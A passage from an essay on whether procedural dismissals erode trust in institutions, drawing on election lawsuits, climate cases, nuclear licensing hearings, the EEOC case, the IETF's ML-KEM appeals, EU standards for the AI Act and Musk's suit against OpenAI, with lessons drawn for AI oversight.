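An AI oversight body might close a dispute on procedural grounds and still answer the underlying question, and these opinions are the closest American example of that remedy. They gave Bernstein and Czopek something to quote, and they may have persuaded people who would otherwise have believed the Instagram post. But neither they nor later answers, including some from outside the courts, stopped the slogan. Georgia recounted all five million of its ballots by hand. Arizona's senate had Cyber Ninjas, a firm that Trump's side had picked, review the vote, and the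 firm found 99 more votes for Joe Biden and 261 fewer for Trump. In July 2022, Danforth and colleagues still put the share of Americans without faith in the country's election results at 30%. Linda Skitka's research on people with strong moral convictions would predict roughly this result.

Some of the dismissals also had a good reason. Wisconsin had told voters and candidates well before the election that people could return absentee ballots in drop boxes, and no candidate objected. After Trump lost, he asked courts to throw out drop-box ballots in two counties that Biden had won heavily. Judges refused, partly because the objection came too late. Bernstein argues that if Trump had objected in time and won in court, those voters could have mailed their ballots or gone to a polling station. The time limit served its purpose by protecting people who had relied on the existing rules, though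 few of those who repeated the word "technicality" are likely to have known that.

Surveys by Bartels and Kramon provide some evidence on whether any of this damaged the courts. They recorded a fall in Republican acceptance after the Texas dismissal, but they had begun in early October, before the Senate confirmed Trump's nominee Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court. The earlier figures change how that fall should be interpreted.

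| Date of survey in 2020 | Latest event | Democrats who said Biden should accept a ruling against him | Republicans who said Trump should accept a ruling against him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–19 October | Trump had nominated Barrett | 69% | 76% |
| 27 October–2 November | The Senate had confirmed Barrett | 62% | 86% |
| 9–14 November | News networks had called the election for Biden | 48% | Slightly under 86% |
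| 18–29 December | The Court had dismissed Texas's suit | 73% | 76% |

After the dismissal, acceptance among Republicans was ten points lower than in late October but no lower than in early October. The most likely explanation is that Barrett's arrival raised Republican hopes of a friendly Court and the dismissal returned them to normal. Among Democrats, acceptance fell 21 points before the Supreme Court had ruled on any challenge to the result. Anyone who looked only at the weeks around a ruling could have mistaken a change already under way for an effect of the ruling.

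It is not clear that the loss lasted. Bartels and Kramon asked Americans a different question after Biden's inauguration, and support for the Court's power to decide election disputes was generally high in both parties. It was slightly higher among Republicans, whose candidate the Court had turned away. They also report that James Gibson found no decline in the Court's legitimacy between June and December 2020.

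Bartels and Kramon are more pessimistic than these figures suggest, arguing that the courts' failure to serve as a final arbiter contributed to the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. They concede that it may be too much to expect a procedural dismissal of a weak lawsuit to settle an election. That concession is close to the third premise, which their surveys could not test.

Distrust of elections persisted. Onlookers developed lasting doubts, as the fourth premise predicts, but they seem to have doubted mainly the elections and much less the court that declined to examine them. The same could easily happen with AI. If a regulator dismisses a complaint that a developer skipped its safety tests, people may remain suspicious of the developer, or of AI companies generally, while their opinion of the regulator changes little.

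### Two climate cases

In 2015, 21 young Americans sued the federal government, arguing that it had violated their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels for decades while knowing the danger. The case, *Juliana v. United States*, never came to trial. In January 2020 a federal appeals court ordered its dismissal by two votes to one. Judge Andrew Hurwitz, writing for the majority, accepted that some of the plaintiffs had suffered real injuries and that federal policy might well have contributed to them. But the plaintiffs wanted an order requiring the government to plan an end to fossil-fuel emissions. Hurwitz concluded, "reluctantly", that no court had the power to give one, so the plaintiffs had no standing. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects a right to a liveable climate. The plaintiffs amended their complaint, the appeals court ordered a second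 dismissal in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025.

A Swiss dispute began in much the same way but ended with a ruling on the substance. The KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older women, and four of its members argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy endangered them, because heatwaves kill older women at a higher rate. Swiss authorities and courts refused to examine the substance, mainly because they did not consider the women affected closely enough. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights also ruled the four women's complaints inadmissible, because they had not met its strict test for showing that they were personally victims. But it let the association bring the case and found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life.

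The European judges found a second violation. The Swiss courts had denied the association access to a court by dismissing its claim without seriously considering it. On this view, the procedural dismissals were themselves a failure of procedural justice. This finding concerns normative legitimacy, so it would stand even if every Swiss citizen had been content with the dismissals.

The court answered the Swiss women's question and was criticised for doing so. Within about two months, both chambers of the Swiss parliament had adopted declarations accusing the European judges of judicial activism and maintaining that Switzerland was already doing enough. The Swiss People's Party, the largest in parliament, wanted the country to leave the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the court belongs. These critics had lost on the merits, but they too attacked the procedure, arguing that the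 judges should never have taken up the question.

So a court may be accused of avoiding the issue if it stops at procedure, and of overreaching if it goes on to decide. Protests against procedural endings are always easy to find, so the comparison that matters is with the protests an answer would have provoked from the other side. The Swiss reaction came mostly from politicians, who had their own climate policy to defend, so it is a poor guide to how far ordinary Swiss people trusted the European court afterwards.

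### Hearings on nuclear plants

Most procedural endings never make headlines, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has been producing such endings for decades. The Atomic Energy Act requires it to grant a hearing to anyone who asks for one and "whose interest may be affected". The commission requires that person to have standing and to put forward at least one admissible "contention", a specific objection to the licence application.

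The commission grants standing generously. For most important reactor licences, it presumes that an accident could harm anyone who lives within 50 miles or often spends time there. Companies have argued that this presumption is out of date, because courts now require an injury that is actual or imminent and a serious accident is improbable. The commission rejected the argument twice in 2009. In one of those cases, about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, the licensing board reasoned that the applicant's own analysis of accident probabilities is the only one available when objections are due, so neighbours could never test it if they first had to prove that an accident was likely.

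The commission is strict about contentions. An objector must state the facts or expert opinions behind the objection and show a genuine dispute with the applicant. The objector must explain what is wrong with something in the application, such as an inspection plan, rather than just say that an old reactor is dangerous. This usually means finding an expert.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history of these rules traces their strictness to the years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Objectors wanted to raise the accident in other plants' hearings, and licensing was already slowing down. Reactors that entered the process in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to begin commercial operation. In 1981, researchers predicted that those that entered in 1970 would average more than 12 years. Hearings were only one cause of the delay, but finished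 plants were at risk of standing idle while lawyers argued, and the commission feared that this could cost billions of dollars. The House of Representatives' appropriations committee told the commission that Congress had already decided in favour of nuclear energy and was not paying it to reopen the question. A task force began revising the hearing rules, and the requirement for facts or expert opinion followed.

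The licence renewal for Oyster Creek, a plant in New Jersey, shows how the rules work. Citizens' groups raised several contentions about the owner's plans for detecting corrosion in a safety structure. The licensing board denied all but one without a hearing and found that the remaining one lacked merit. The commission renewed the licence, and the groups lost in a federal appeals court.

Rejecting a contention as unsupported is partly a decision on the merits and partly a procedural one, because it judges the contention's strength without testing it. The commission's staff still review the plant, because they review every application whether or not anyone objects. But the objector loses the chance to question the applicant's case before independent judges, and the public doesn't learn what that questioning might have revealed.

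The proportion of contentions that boards admit would not settle whether the rules are too strict. A low rate might mean that boards turn away good objections, or that people file many bad ones. A high rate might mean only that the rule has deterred everyone without a lawyer and an engineer.

Critics say the stricter rule is unfair because objectors must produce their evidence at the start, when the applicant holds most of it. They include the Union of Concerned Scientists, which challenged the rule in court and lost in 1990. Defenders reply that without a threshold anyone could hold up a power station by raising vague fears. In *NIA Public Comments*, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group that wants faster licensing, supports keeping a chance for the public to raise concerns but asks the commission for guidance on the "consistent and strict application" of the tests to late contentions,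 so as to exclude immaterial ones.

The comments respond to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a March proposal to finish most contested hearings within 8 to 14 months. Objectors would have to supply more of their case in the first filing. After a set date, boards would admit only contentions that raise critical issues. Filing a new contention would no longer be enough to hold up a licence. The commission expects the changes to save objectors, the industry and itself a net $51.7 million over five years. It also proposes to cut the parties' duty to disclose documents to each other, arguing that technology has made information easier to find. This would somewhat worsen the problem the critics describe.

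In a 1976 ruling on the proposed Pebble Springs plant in Oregon, the commission let licensing boards admit people to hearings who lacked standing but had something to contribute, partly because it considered public participation vital to "establishing public confidence" in its work. If the commission was right, and the fourth premise is too, decades of strict admission should have eroded that confidence.

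A study could look for this effect by comparing trust in the commission around plants where boards admitted an objection with trust around plants where boards refused them all, before and after each decision. Researchers could use the 50-mile presumption to choose whom to survey, since it identifies the people the commission itself regards as having an interest in each plant. The comparison would be imperfect because boards probably refuse more objections where the objectors are poorer or worse organised. It might also find nothing, because hardly anybody hears about a rejected objection, and those who do usually hear from the losing side or a local reporter. An obscure regulator may therefore escape the loss of trust that the fourth premise predicts until a plant, or an AI system, that was the subject of a refused objection later fails.

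### A judge who was troubled

In January 2025 an executive order declared that the US government recognises two sexes. According to the lawsuit that followed, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against workplace discrimination, then stopped processing complaints of discrimination based on gender identity. It later resumed processing complaints about hiring, firing and promotion, but not those about harassment or retaliation. In May it told state agencies that it would no longer pay them to handle gender identity complaints on its behalf.

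FreeState Justice, a Baltimore nonprofit that gives free legal help to LGBTQ+ people, sued in July 2025. It argued that the policy broke the Civil Rights Act, the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and the law on how agencies make decisions. In *FreeState Justice v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland disposed of all six claims in ten pages without answering them. Chief Judge George Russell III decided the case on the written filings and held no hearing.

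Russell relied on *United States v. Texas*, a 2023 case in which two states had tried to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, because the executive branch decides whom to arrest and prosecute. Russell reasoned that an agency's choice of which complaints to investigate is the same kind of decision. FreeState replied that the immigration policy had set priorities, whereas the EEOC was throwing out whole categories of complaint. The Supreme Court had listed situations that might be decided differently, including one in which the executive "wholly abandoned" its legal duty to make arrests or bring prosecutions. Russell quoted the list in a footnote and said, without explaining why, that none of it applied.

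The phrase "deeply troubling" drew added notice to the opinion. "While deeply troubling," Russell wrote, the court agreed that the EEOC's decision was a discretionary one that it had no authority to review. The grammar leaves it unclear whether Russell was troubled by the policy or by the court's inability to review it. Ohio Employer Law Blog, which comments on employment law for businesses, took the words to describe the EEOC's conduct and called the phrase "remarkable". On that reading, Russell came as close to an opinion on the merits as a judge without jurisdiction can. But a policy can be troubling and lawful, and Russell did not decide whether the EEOC broke the law.

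The dismissal was without prejudice, so FreeState may refile if it can show standing. The Franczek law firm's page *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to EEOC’s Shift Away from Investigating Gender Identity* stresses that the ruling did not change discrimination law and that claims based on gender identity remain viable. Elsheikh (2025) describes a parallel case about a different kind of complaint, *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*, in which a judge in Washington found that a worker had no standing to challenge the EEOC for closing its investigation but could still sue her employer, Amazon. Such workers lose an investigation at the government's expense. FreeState said that the EEOC's process had also given it evidence for its clients, such as employers' written accounts of what happened. Neither court decided whether the EEOC may lawfully refuse a whole category of complaints.

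Nobody seems to have measured whether the dismissal changed trust in the court or the agency, and so few Americans probably noticed it that a national poll would be unlikely to detect a change. The recorded reactions come from people with a professional interest. They help test the idea that people blame an institution for not giving an answer, because the losing side did not publicly criticize the judge. Savage (2026), in *Judge Tosses Lawsuit Over EEOC’s Transgender Workplace Rollback*, quotes Liz Theran of the National Women's Law Center, one of the two groups that represented FreeState. Theran said the center was considering its options and criticized the EEOC, which she said "cannot single out workers it wants to protect". However, lawyers who may appear before the same judge again have reason to avoid criticizing the judge in public.

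Ohio Employer Law Blog thought FreeState had a point and that the outcome could be "maddening", but it still defended the dismissal, arguing that judges who answer every question that seems important to them end up making policy. Someone with plenty of diffuse support for the courts reasons this way. We can't assume that a member of the public who has never heard of standing would do the same.

The National Women's Law Center's page on the case, *FreeState Justice v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*, makes the best argument against the ruling. It argues that if courts cannot review such a policy, the EEOC could refuse every complaint from Black workers, or Catholics, or men, and no judge could stop it. In the earlier Washington case, the judge had already answered this kind of objection, writing that an agency's discretion applies "across the board", and not only when courts approve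 of how the agency uses it. That reply is consistent, but it concedes that courts could not stop such refusals. An American AI regulator that quietly stopped examining one class of safety complaint would probably be just as hard to challenge in federal court.

The press headlines listed on the page can give readers different impressions of the same dismissal. One describes a Baltimore legal aid group as "Smacked Down", which sounds like a defeat on the substance. Another quotes the judge's word "Troubling" next to the news of the dismissal. FreeState filed its notice of appeal on 10 August 2026. The appeals court will first have to decide whether FreeState has standing. If it agrees with Russell that FreeState does not, it will leave the legality of the policy undecided.

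## Standards bodies, where appeals review only the process

Most bodies that write technical standards design their appeals so that the panel never rules on the substance of a dispute, whereas a court that dismisses one case for lack of standing can still rule on the substance of the next. A technical standard is a written specification, for example for a plug, a crane or an encryption method, that companies follow by choice or because a law or contract refers to it. A committee drafts the standard, invites comments, revises it and adopts it by consensus, which means broad agreement after dealing with objections, but not unanimity. Most committee members work for companies, government agencies or universities. Someone who thinks the committee chose an unsafe design can appeal, but the panel will usually ask only whether the committee considered the objection and followed its rules.

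### What an appeal panel may decide

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, requires them to hear procedural appeals. Under its Essential Requirements, these include appeals over "whether a technical issue was afforded due process". An engineer can therefore appeal on the grounds that a committee ignored evidence that a ladder collapses, but the panel won't decide whether the evidence is right.

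The written rules of ISO and IEC, the two big international standards organisations, allow broader appeals. Their joint directives let a national member object that a committee's decision harms safety, health or the environment, and appeals may be "technical or administrative in nature". But an appeal over a draft standard has to raise "questions of principle" or show that the text could hurt the organisations' reputation. Individuals have no right of appeal and must persuade their national standards body to act.

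The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes protocols that computers use to communicate online, lets anyone appeal. Under RFC 2026, its basic procedural document, people can appeal if they think a working group did not consider their views or made "an incorrect technical choice" serious enough to endanger the result. The appeal goes first to the working group's chairs, then to the area director supervising the group, then to a steering group of all the area directors, and last to the Internet Architecture Board. The board's decision is final on procedure and on "all questions of technical merit". The IETF's appeal bodies can therefore rule on substance, and when they review only procedure, they do so by choice.

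Standards bodies have some good reasons to limit appeals to questions of process. A working group may contain many of the world's specialists in its subject, whereas the people who hear appeals have to cover everything the organisation does. If they could replace the group's design with one they preferred, whoever lost the technical argument would probably appeal. Companies also adopt voluntary standards partly because their own engineers helped to agree them.

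An appeal that reviews only the process can uphold a result that somebody has bought, because a committee can reach such a result without breaking its rules. In 1980 a US fire-safety association voted on whether to allow plastic conduit for electrical wiring in buildings. Makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association rejected an appeal on the grounds that the steel companies had circumvented its rules but not violated them, as the US Supreme Court recounts in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988). The plastic conduit maker got a remedy only by suing under antitrust law.

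### Encryption with or without a backup

The best-documented recent appeal concerns TLS, the protocol that protects connections between browsers and websites. The two computers have long used elliptic-curve cryptography to agree on a secret key while others may be listening. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break this cryptography. The industry is already adding "post-quantum" algorithms because an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it years later. The US standards agency NIST published one of these, ML-KEM, in August 2024.

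Both sides in the dispute accept ML-KEM but disagree about whether the IETF should publish a specification for using it alone. A "hybrid" connection uses ML-KEM and elliptic curves together, so an attacker has to break both. With ML-KEM alone, a flaw in that algorithm would expose every recorded session.

The leading objector to adopting the non-hybrid draft is the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein. *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (Bernstein, 2025) is an appeal, so it presents one side's case. Its main example is SIKE, an earlier post-quantum algorithm that a 2019 experiment used on tens of millions of real connections. Researchers broke SIKE in 2022, and a later attack took 11 seconds on the larger keys. The users' data stayed safe against ordinary computers only because the experiment had kept elliptic curves alongside SIKE.

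Bernstein also suspects the motives behind the draft. In 2013 the press published documents showing that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, had a budget of about $250 million a year for making commercial products "exploitable", partly by influencing standards. Bernstein believes that companies want ML-KEM alone because the NSA, which sets the rules for military purchases of cryptography, prefers it. He concedes in the appeal that the NSA has not officially said it will refuse to buy hybrids.

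Supporters answered that buyers who must follow US government standards want the option, that one algorithm is simpler to maintain than two, and that ML-KEM came out of a multi-year public competition. Some software already used ML-KEM alone. Viktor Dukhovni, a supporter, argued on a cryptography mailing list that publication would give people who chose to use ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to do so (Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*). It would also let the IETF attach warnings.

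### Four refusals

In April 2025 the chairs of the TLS working group asked whether the group should adopt the draft, which would mean working on it without yet agreeing to publish it. On 15 April they announced consensus to adopt. Bernstein objected the same day, and the chairs stood by their decision. On 5 June he complained to the two area directors for security that the chairs had erred "both procedurally and in their conclusion" when they declared consensus.

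Paul Wouters, one of the two area directors, declined on 12 June to consider the content of Bernstein's complaint. He objected that Bernstein's email account might charge strangers $250 to deliver a message, that the complaint was a PDF on Bernstein's own website, and that it contained a paragraph refusing to let the IETF publish modified versions, although under IETF policy every contributor grants that right. Bernstein replied that RFC 2026 does not let area directors refuse on such grounds, since under it they "shall attempt to resolve the dispute", and he appealed to the steering group in August.

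The steering group (IESG) took seven weeks to decide the appeal. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), it rejected the objection about email but upheld the one about rights. It concluded that Bernstein had never submitted a complaint that anyone could process, denied the appeal and gave him 14 days to file again. It also acknowledged that Wouters could have disregarded the offending paragraph and dealt with the rest.

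On the day of that reply, 1 October, the steering group also issued new rules on the format of appeals. Bernstein removed the paragraph and refiled on 6 October, and Wouters turned the complaint down the next day for not following the format. Bernstein (2025) objects in *Complaint to IESG regarding AD decision* that nobody had announced the new rules to participants before he refiled. Wouters gave another reason in his reply on the IETF mailing list, that the new email and PDF both still contained language rejecting the IETF's terms. A plain-text version filed on 13 October was also turned down.

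| Bernstein filed | With | Response | Question the response answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2025 | Area directors | Wouters declined to process it | None about consensus |
| 12 August 2025 | Steering group | Denied, with leave to refile | Whether Wouters had followed procedure |
| 6 October 2025 | Area directors | Wouters declined to process it | None about consensus |
| 13 October 2025 | Area directors | Wouters declined to process it | None about consensus |
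| 15 October 2025 | Steering group | Sent one question to Wouters | Whether the chairs had properly declared consensus |
| 23 December 2025, refiled 16 January 2026 | Steering group | Rejected the first version over an outside web link, then declined to overturn the chairs | Whether to overturn the declaration |
| April 2026 | Architecture board | Denied on 30 June | Whether the chairs had stayed within their discretion |

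The table leaves out Bernstein's separate appeals about secrecy and other matters.

A procedural limit protects a body's legitimacy when the purpose of the limit requires the body to refuse to consider the content. The IETF needs the right to modify contributions because other people have to revise its drafts, but it can answer a complaint without revising it. The steering group later accepted two appeals containing similar notices, which suggests that the rule's purpose did not require the early refusals. If Bernstein had deleted one paragraph in June, the content could have been considered four months earlier, or Wouters would at least have had fewer reasons to refuse.

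### The one question that got an answer

On 31 October 2025 the steering group changed course. It noted that the latest appeal again contained "non-conformant" text about rights, and that Bernstein had not replied when asked to remove it, but it decided to ignore the text this time (IESG, 2025). It declined to reopen the arguments about format, copyright and transparency. However, it found that the appeal left unresolved whether the chairs had appropriately declared "rough consensus" to adopt the draft, and it decided that this question should be "evaluated on its merits".

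The steering group gave the job to Wouters, who had refused the complaint three times. An area director would normally assess such a question first anyway, and the steering group remarked that Bernstein had never put it to Wouters concisely and without procedural complications. The next morning, Bernstein emailed the architecture board that the steering group had "finally instructed" Wouters to deal with the matter. He dropped half of one of his five requests to the board and kept the rest.

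Wouters replied on the IETF list later that day that the chairs had been right, and counted 30 participants in the April call, of whom 23 favoured adoption, 6 opposed it and 1 was ambivalent. In the August appeal, Bernstein had counted 20 in favour, 2 conditionally in favour and 7 against. The two lists name almost exactly the same people. The totals differ because Wouters added the draft's author to the supporters, counted the two conditional supporters as supporters, and classed as ambivalent one person whom Bernstein had listed as an opponent.

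Bernstein and Wouters disagree about the meaning of consensus. Bernstein holds that it requires general agreement, fair consideration of every comment, an attempt to resolve each objection, and a written reason for overriding any that remain. Wouters considered it enough that support was broad and the objections did not outweigh it. In *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus*, Bernstein (2026) complains that Wouters never defined the term, and the answer Wouters posted does not define it.

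In his answer, Wouters pointed out that nobody knows of a "basic flaw" in ML-KEM and attributed most of the opposition to "personal opinions of risk and trust". But he was weighing those opinions to decide whether the chairs had misjudged the group, not whether the IETF could safely publish the design. So the question that the steering group wanted judged "on its merits" was itself about procedure, and the safety of encryption without a backup remained a matter for the working group.

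Bernstein was partly responsible for this. RFC 2026 would have allowed him to complain that the group had made a dangerous technical choice. He argued at length that it had, but he formally challenged the declaration of consensus instead. Someone who wants a body like this to rule on safety has to ask it to, and even then it may send the question back to the specialists.

### What the architecture board did not decide

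The appeal reached the board in April 2026, and the board denied it on 30 June. In its response, the board said that Wouters's first account of the April 2025 call had not accurately described the record, though a more precise account followed. Opponents of the draft soon quoted that remark in the working group, which was by then deciding whether to publish.

In July the board issued a notice to stop people reading the denial "more broadly than intended". *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Wouters, 2026) reproduces the notice to correct an opponent; Wouters was by then openly a party to the dispute. The board had not found that consensus was absent, that Wouters had acted in bad faith, or that the chairs had exceeded their discretion under IETF rules. It took no position on anything else before the working group.

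Wouters decided that the chairs were right, whereas the board decided only that it had no grounds to say they had exceeded their discretion. RFC 2026 gives the board the final decision on technical merit, but the board did not use that power.

After the Musk verdict, OpenAI's lawyer treated a finding that the suit was filed too late as proof that it was a sham. In this case, the losing side treated a passing criticism as a partial victory. A short notice listing what a body has not decided takes little effort to write, but this one came after the quotation had spread.

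### Three attempts to publish

The objectors could argue about safety during a "last call", when a working group's chairs invite objections before sending a draft for publication. After the first, in November 2025, the chairs found no consensus to publish the text as it stood. The second, in February 2026, drew 22 statements against publication and 21 in favour, by Bernstein's count.

The third last call ran from 24 June to 8 July 2026. IETF's *WG Last Call* (2026) promised that the group would drop the draft without rough consensus, and asked people to "refrain from further discussion" because they had been through most of the arguments several times. The chairs justified trying again by citing recent changes, including more promotion of hybrids. One earlier critic, Muhammad Usama Sardar, agreed that the new draft resolved his technical objections. *NSA and IETF, part 8* (2026), on Bernstein's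 blog cr.yp.to, replies that the changes answered only three of the 22 people who had objected in February, while 15 had objected to the security risk itself. It also points out that, whatever ML-KEM's merits, nothing limits the number of last calls, so supporters can try again after losing, but the group is finished with the document once they win.

According to an objectors' call to take part, Bernstein had to make this case while moderators held his posts for approval, for up to two business days, because of a copyright footnote. The same call reports that two days after the holds began, the architecture board told him that the last call was the right place for his technical objections. Danyliw (2026), accepting the January appeal on behalf of the steering group as IETF chair, had warned that people who kept adding such notices might face moderation. Still, a body that sends an objector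 elsewhere for an answer on substance should check that he can speak there.

On 19 July the chairs declared rough consensus to publish. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that supporters outnumbered opponents overall, and that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and those with demonstrated expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked how they arrived at this. The chairs answered that the emails were public, that no threshold defines rough consensus, and that they would release no further analysis. Ivezic, a consultant who sells advice on quantum security, thinks the group reached a defensible answer but criticizes the counting, because anyone who publishes a fraction has to be able to explain it.

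People on both sides also doubted the count because they suspected that the vote had been packed. The blog recorded 60 opponents on the list by 6 July, up from six or seven in April 2025, and accused supporters of packing the vote with employees of the NSA and its allies. Salz (2026), who defended the process in the same mailing-list thread, wrote that the chairs were free to ignore dozens of people who joined in July to oppose the draft. Gutmann (2026), who had objected to the draft, thought that both sides had tried to stack what was effectively a vote. The steel conduit case raised the same problem. Because the IETF lets anyone join, its chairs have to discount some participants' views, and outsiders have to trust the chairs to do so fairly.

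Campaigning explains at least part of the rise from seven opponents to 60, because objectors were publicly asking people to join. The refusal to answer may also have contributed, but nobody has surveyed the participants about their trust in the IETF. There is some evidence that an answer would not have calmed things, since Bernstein got one on 1 November 2025 and appealed twice more. However, that answer came within hours from the official who had been refusing him since June, so it was a poor test of whether an answer can help.

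The steering group then asked the whole IETF for comments until 13 August, and a reviewer from its security directorate rated the draft "Ready" (Melnikov, in *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*). By October 2026 the draft was waiting for an editor to prepare it for publication. The security section of *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) cites proofs that TLS keeps its protections with ML-KEM alone. Those proofs assume that ML-KEM is secure, which the objectors do not want to rely on. The text tells implementers to weigh for themselves whether to use ML-KEM alone or a hybrid.

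The IETF will publish the document as informational and mark the algorithms "N" in the public registry, while it marks the main hybrid as recommended. Under the registry's rules, "N" means that the IETF "has made no statement about the suitability" of the mechanism. Readers of the registry can see which option the IETF prefers, but after 18 months of appeals and last calls, the IETF has taken no formal position on whether ML-KEM alone is good enough.

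### Europe's standards for AI

The European Union is relying on the same kind of process for AI. CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. In 2023 the European Commission asked them to write standards for the EU's AI Act, on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing them.

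These standards are voluntary, but Article 40 of the Act gives companies a strong reason to use them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a high-risk AI system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A committee's decision about how much testing is enough can therefore determine, in practice, how much testing the law requires.

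Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, which comment on drafts and vote on them, whereas anyone can join an IETF group by email. Consumer, trade-union and environmental organisations that EU law recognises can take part and comment but have no vote on the text. These rules make it much harder for people to flood the committee in its last fortnight, but also for an unpaid expert with a good objection to join.

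The appeal rules resemble those of ISO and IEC. A national member can challenge a committee's decision, mainly by arguing that it broke the rules or raises a question of principle. Someone whose only objection is that the standard's test for bias is too weak would have to persuade a national body first, or use the separate complaint routes under the AI Act.

Unlike the IETF, the EU has a second check, on the substance of a standard. Under its 2012 regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a standard does not fully satisfy the law it supports. The Commission can then refuse to publish the standard's reference, publish it with restrictions or withdraw it. In 2015, for example, it restricted a standard for earth-moving machinery, so that following its clause on operator visibility no longer counted as meeting the law. This could have happened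 even if the committee had followed every procedure. However, the people who might be hurt cannot start this process themselves.

Most of the public argument about JTC 21 has concerned its speed and its membership. The committee missed the date the Commission had asked for, the end of April 2025. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures. CEN and CENELEC can publish a draft without the usual separate final vote if it does well in the public enquiry, when national bodies collect comments and vote. Small groups chosen from the experts already involved would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the wider working groups saw them again.

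There is a fair case for skipping the final vote, since a company can hardly prepare to meet requirements whose details nobody has written. But without that vote, a national body can't reject the final text after seeing what the committee did with its comments. The public might not mind, since replacing one respectable procedure with another hardly affected acceptance in the Swedish experiments. However, one of the largest effects in those experiments came when the organiser was openly biased, so suspicion about who sits in the small groups could do more harm than the missing vote.

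In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies. This does not show that anyone weakened a standard, and companies employ many of the people who know how to test AI systems. An appeal panel could decide whether the technical boards were entitled to skip a vote, but it would probably not consider whether the drafting groups had made the tests too easy.

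The IETF could publish ML-KEM alone and mark it as unevaluated. The Commission cannot do that with an AI standard it believes may be too weak, because publishing the reference without restriction creates the legal presumption. If the committee leaves a safety question open, the Commission must either answer it by restricting or withholding the reference, or accept the committee's text as good enough.

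## AI disputes that ended, or may end, without an answer

The fifth premise is that AI oversight depends so heavily on public support that it could not survive losses of support that a long-established court would. Few disputes could test this, and most of them are less than a year old. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended because of a deadline. A much broader suit, which four nonprofits brought in San Francisco in November 2026, could end on any of several procedural grounds before a judge considers whether AI companies are breaking the law. Many other complaints will never reach a judge, because only a public official can bring them to court.

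### Three weeks of testimony

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million or $44 million (press reports differ), and left its board in 2018. The next year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. In 2024 Musk sued, accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, of unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means misusing assets donated for a charitable purpose. He accused Microsoft of helping them. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, he wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the company's restructuring and move up to $134 billion into OpenAI's nonprofit arm.

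On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors reached a verdict in less than two hours. The news interrupted a hearing on what should happen if OpenAI lost, Michigan Public reports. The jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final decision, adopted it immediately.

Musk had three years to sue, and the case depended on when that period began. He testified that he realized how far OpenAI had departed from its mission only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion. That would have given him until 2025. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first investment were public knowledge in 2019, which would have made the deadline 2022. Time limits may be harder to justify for ordinary people, who can rarely see inside an AI company, but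 Musk had been a founder, a major donor and a board member, so few complainants would have less excuse for missing one.

Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft described the verdict differently. Musk wrote on X that the court had ruled only on "a calendar technicality" (The American Bazaar) and that Altman and Brockman had certainly enriched themselves. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he added (The Decoder, 2026). OpenAI's lead trial lawyer took the verdict as proof that the suit was a sham. Microsoft, in a statement that Goldman quotes, welcomed the decision to dismiss the claims "as untimely". Only Microsoft described what the jurors had decided, since the verdict form shows that they answered the questions about the deadline and never reached the allegations.

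The first premise, that a procedural ending leaves the merits unanswered, was true in law in this case. In public, though, the two camps still drew contradictory conclusions about the merits.

Musk's case is hard for the wider argument because he had ample chance to be heard. He spent three days on the witness stand, and Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive also testified. If people mainly want to be heard, this should have been close to an ideal procedural ending, but Musk still rejected it. He might well have rejected a loss on the merits just as loudly, so we can't tell from his reaction whether leaving the merits undecided made things worse. Nobody seems to have polled onlookers about the judge or the court.

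Judge Gonzalez Rogers could probably have ruled on the merits. The jury was advisory, so she was hearing the same evidence as the jurors and deciding the case herself. She could have found that the claims were late and added, as courts sometimes do, that they would have failed anyway. There were good reasons not to. The extra finding would have changed nothing for the parties and given an appeals court more to examine. It might also have forced her to decide first whether a donor can enforce a charitable trust at all. The Next Web reports that the conventional legal view leaves this to state authorities, so Musk might have lost on standing, another procedural ground, even if he had sued in 2020.

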